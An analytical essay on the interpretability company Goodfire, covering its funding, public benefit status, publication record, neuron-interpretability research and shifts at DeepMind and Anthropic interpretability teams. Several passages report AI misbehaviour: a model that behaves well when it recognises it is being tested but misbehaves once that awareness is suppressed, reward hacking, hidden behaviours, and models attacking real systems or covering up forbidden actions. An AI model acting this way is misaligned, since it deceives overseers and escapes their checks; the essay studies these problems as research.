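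If the $200 million figure is right, Goodfire's valuation rose about sixfold in ten months. Goodfire raised the April 2025 money partly to develop Ember, yet its valuation reached $1.25 billion in the same month it announced the end of Ember's public interface. Sales of steering can hardly explain the increase, so investors were probably paying for the researchers and for products that Goodfire might sell later.

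More of Goodfire's known money has come from investors than from customers, which complicates the premise that a firm researches what its customers pay for. Investors can wait longer for results than a customer with a faulty model, so they leave room for basic research. They still want the company to become much more valuable, though a takeover could achieve that even if the company sold little. OpenAI reportedly explored buying the company for more than $5 billion, four times Goodfire's February valuation.

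Anthropic invested in Goodfire's April 2025 round. Ho told Sequoia Capital that, as far as Ho knew, Goodfire was the first company Anthropic had invested in. Dario Amodei called this kind of interpretability one of the best bets for making AI systems understandable and steerable. Goodfire did not disclose the size of Anthropic's stake. At a $200 million valuation, the whole $50 million round would have bought about a quarter of the company. Anthropic was one of at least seven investors and did not lead the round, so its share was probably much smaller. Goodfire did not name Anthropic among the investors in February 2026, but that list was incomplete.

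### What public benefit status requires

Ho recommended in 2023 that safety companies become public benefit corporations, and Goodfire became one. Ho thought that stronger safeguards might be preferable in principle, but that investors would avoid unusual structures after OpenAI's non-profit board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Ho also saw little need for such safeguards at organisations that don't pose much catastrophic risk themselves.

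Most American startups with venture funding incorporate in Delaware, and Goodfire probably did too. Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. The company must report to its shareholders on that benefit at least every two years, but the law doesn't require it to publish the report or hire an outside auditor.

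Directors of a public benefit corporation can spend money on safety research that no customer wants, and the law protects them well if shareholders object. The law doesn't require them to spend any particular amount. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit against the public benefit, and in a private company those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. Shareholders can also vote to give up public benefit status.

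Goodfire's stated purpose, advancing humanity's understanding of AI, is broad enough to cover a painting tool, a database of gene variants or a study of deception, so it gives the company little reason to choose one over another. Apollo's independent directors may do more to protect its mission, depending on how much power they have.

### What Goodfire has published

If sales determined Goodfire's research, its publications should mostly be about products. The count below covers 18 research posts and papers from September 2024 to November 2026, and leaves out product announcements, customer stories and essays without new results. Eleven are listed beneath the April 2025 and February 2026 funding announcements. The other seven are the studies of Rakuten's filter, Alzheimer's biomarkers, gene variants, feature rewards and reward hacking, and two recent pieces on neurons.

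Each piece of research counts once, under its main purpose. Work on how models function in general or on the tools for studying them counts as basic research, even if it might later help with safety or sales.

| Main purpose | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research and methods | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Control or performance of a model or product | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Scientific discovery | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
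| Detecting misbehaviour | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The 2025 basic research includes a study of a reasoning model and a method for breaking a model's weights into simpler parts. The two pieces on misbehaviour are the reward-hacking study and *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, which is about detecting when a model recognises that it is being tested. The method for finding problems in training data counts as performance because developers can use it on any behaviour, but Goodfire tested it on harmful requests, so it could also reasonably go in the last row.

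Basic research is the largest group among the 18 pieces, which is hard to reconcile with the strict claim that firms study only what buyers pay for. But only two pieces are mainly about detecting misbehaviour, which is few for a company that describes alignment as its mission. Both are from 2026, when demand for safety work was growing.

The sample leaves out much of what Goodfire has published, since its applied research list alone had about 30 titles after Paint with Ember. The count also misses confidential work for customers, so it probably makes Goodfire look more like a university laboratory than it is. A short post and a year-long project count equally.

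Goodfire's open release of its sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also helped researchers who will never become customers. The release weakened the company's position as a seller of steering, so it is reasonable evidence that Goodfire values open research, although it was good publicity too.

### The case for readable neurons

Goodfire's most widely discussed research challenges the reason for using SAEs at all. A neuron is one of the model's own small computing units. In many current language models, it calculates an activation $a$ from the list of numbers $x$ and then adds a multiple of a fixed direction $v$ to that list:

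$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad x_{\text{new}} = x + a\,v$$

Here $g$, $u$ and $v$ are learned lists of weights, and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The activation can be positive or negative, and researchers call each sign a *pole* of the neuron. In practice many neurons add to $x$ at once.

Researchers had mostly given up on interpreting neurons one at a time because many seemed to respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a model with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were supposed to separate those concepts.

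In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread its early evidence, including a circuit that Cammarata had helped discover in 2019. Many of a neuron's apparently unrelated jobs turn out to be connected once researchers see how the neuron developed. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". A tool that examines only the text would list "iy" and "do it yourself" as two unrelated jobs.

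In Cammarata's preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two results come from different models and tools, so the gap between them isn't a precise measure of progress. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how much weak activity is counted and what counts as "one thing".

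The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. It reports three main tests on a version of Qwen that sends each token to a few specialised subnetworks, called experts.

- **How many neurons matter at once?** They switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts. The model's prediction error rose by 2.9%.
- **Can a description predict when a neuron fires?** A judge model that had only the description could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
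- **Can a description stand in for the neuron?** They switched a neuron off, then replaced its strong activations with values guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.

These results make the essay's case much stronger, but random text is an easy comparison. A description such as "sailing ships" would do well against random text even if the neuron responded to only one famous ship.

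inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tried the switching-off test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% increase in error. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest needed 21.5%. The largest model's share was lower, but it still needed about twenty times as many neurons, because it has so many more. Both shares are also well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. A person trying to explain one answer from a large model would therefore have far more neurons to read, even if each had a clear label.

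In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another LessWrong writer, testingthewaters (2026), asked which texts Goodfire had used and suggested trying gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn on the spot. Testing such texts matters for safety because the worst behaviour may appear only on unusual inputs. A neuron that behaves as described on ordinary web pages might do something else during an attack.

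Shone and Dunlap, working through Anthropic's fellows programme, reached a similar view of neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), but were more modest about what neurons could do. The neurons they selected to detect harmful text usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though better than keyword search. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in a model. Anthropic owns part of Goodfire, but that is a weak reason to suspect the result.

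The research could help Goodfire's business. Every customer's model already has neurons, so if Silico's agent can describe them directly, Goodfire could begin work on a new model without first training an SAE. A non-profit auditor that reads the papers could skip that training too.

### Does publicity reward overstatement?

The essay's title is bolder than its text, and readers responded to the title. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, one researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history and another the most important AI paper of the year.

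Others were much less impressed. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and thought the essay misled the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall outlook.

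Potts made this criticism before the technical companion appeared, and "hunch" is too harsh a word for the work now. Hilton's objection is harder to answer. The 90% figure concerns whether a neuron has a recognisable job, while Hilton's objection concerns how much of the whole computation anyone can explain. Researchers could identify what most neurons do and still be unable to explain how the model produces a given output. Cammarata accepts that some readers went too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

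Goodfire had plenty to gain from the attention. The essay came out after a summer of incidents with AI agents, when companies wanted to hear that they could understand their models. The Information reported that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during the takeover talks, but the essay can't have prompted the talks, which began before it appeared. Ho also made a bold public prediction in 2025, when he told Sequoia Capital that in 2028 "we're gonna figure it all out", and one of the hosts joked that this would be just in time for the next funding round.

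None of this shows that Goodfire exaggerated to raise money. Cammarata publicly withdrew an interpretation that had helped establish the field, which people rarely do to promote themselves, and put caveats beside the main numbers. University researchers also benefit from attention to their work, but a company selling shares has an additional reason to choose a hopeful headline.

Overstated claims about safety are also more dangerous than overstated claims about performance. If Goodfire promises a more accurate model, the customer can test it and complain, but a regulator or board has no comparable test and may become less cautious if Goodfire persuades it that researchers can read neural networks. Quick criticism from people like Potts and Hilton offers some protection, but they can only criticise what Goodfire publishes.

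### The same shift without steering to sell

Two large research teams changed direction around the same time as Goodfire, though neither sold feature steering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team would instead work on specific problems that matter for the safe arrival of advanced AI, and measure progress with tasks that can be tested on current models.

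The team's disappointment with SAEs was an important reason. It had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct a model's activity, and later concluded that this accuracy didn't measure whether they were useful. The researchers had expected SAE probes to work better on unfamiliar data, but mostly found that they didn't. They noted an exception for personal data, citing what appears to be Goodfire's Rakuten study. That research was done for a retailer, but it was also useful evidence for a laboratory with no stake in the sale.

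Their leading example of practical work is a safety use of steering. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release and found no misaligned behaviour in its existing tests. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. The researchers found a direction in the model's activity that represented this awareness, and when they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The edited model would not be sold as a chatbot, but the edit let testers see misbehaviour that the ordinary tests had missed. SAE features did no better at this than a simpler steering direction.

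Nanda and colleagues deny that they changed course to prove their usefulness to Google, and say they have a lot of freedom to pursue long-term impact. They are not neutral judges of their own motives, but outside researchers had recommended much the same approach. One commenter objected that demanding a clear path to impact discourages the open-ended curiosity behind major discoveries. The team conceded that this might be true and that some of the field should continue curiosity-driven work. A donor or research manager can therefore narrow a research programme even when no customer is involved.

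Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had mainly aimed to explain models fully, but now favoured work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Another reason was the need to investigate incidents in which models had attacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

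Goodfire would have had good reasons to move away from feature steering even if a charity had funded it entirely. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had disappointed researchers across the field, and models had become capable enough to cause urgent problems. These changes make a purely commercial explanation of Goodfire's history less convincing.

A team's source of funding may influence what it works on next. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic chose nearer-term work on safety, while Goodfire built a product that mainly improves models and helps scientists. The two teams also face commercial pressure, since their companies sell AI, but they don't have to find a customer for each project. Anthropic's team also works alongside people who need to know why Claude misbehaved.

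Goodfire's neuron research doesn't fit the predicted drift, however. In the autumn of 2026, while Anthropic was moving away from full explanation, Goodfire was publishing a long and expensive argument that full explanation might be easier than people thought. No known customer had ordered the work. Investors probably paid for it, and whether Goodfire can keep doing such research will depend partly on what they expect when the money runs low.
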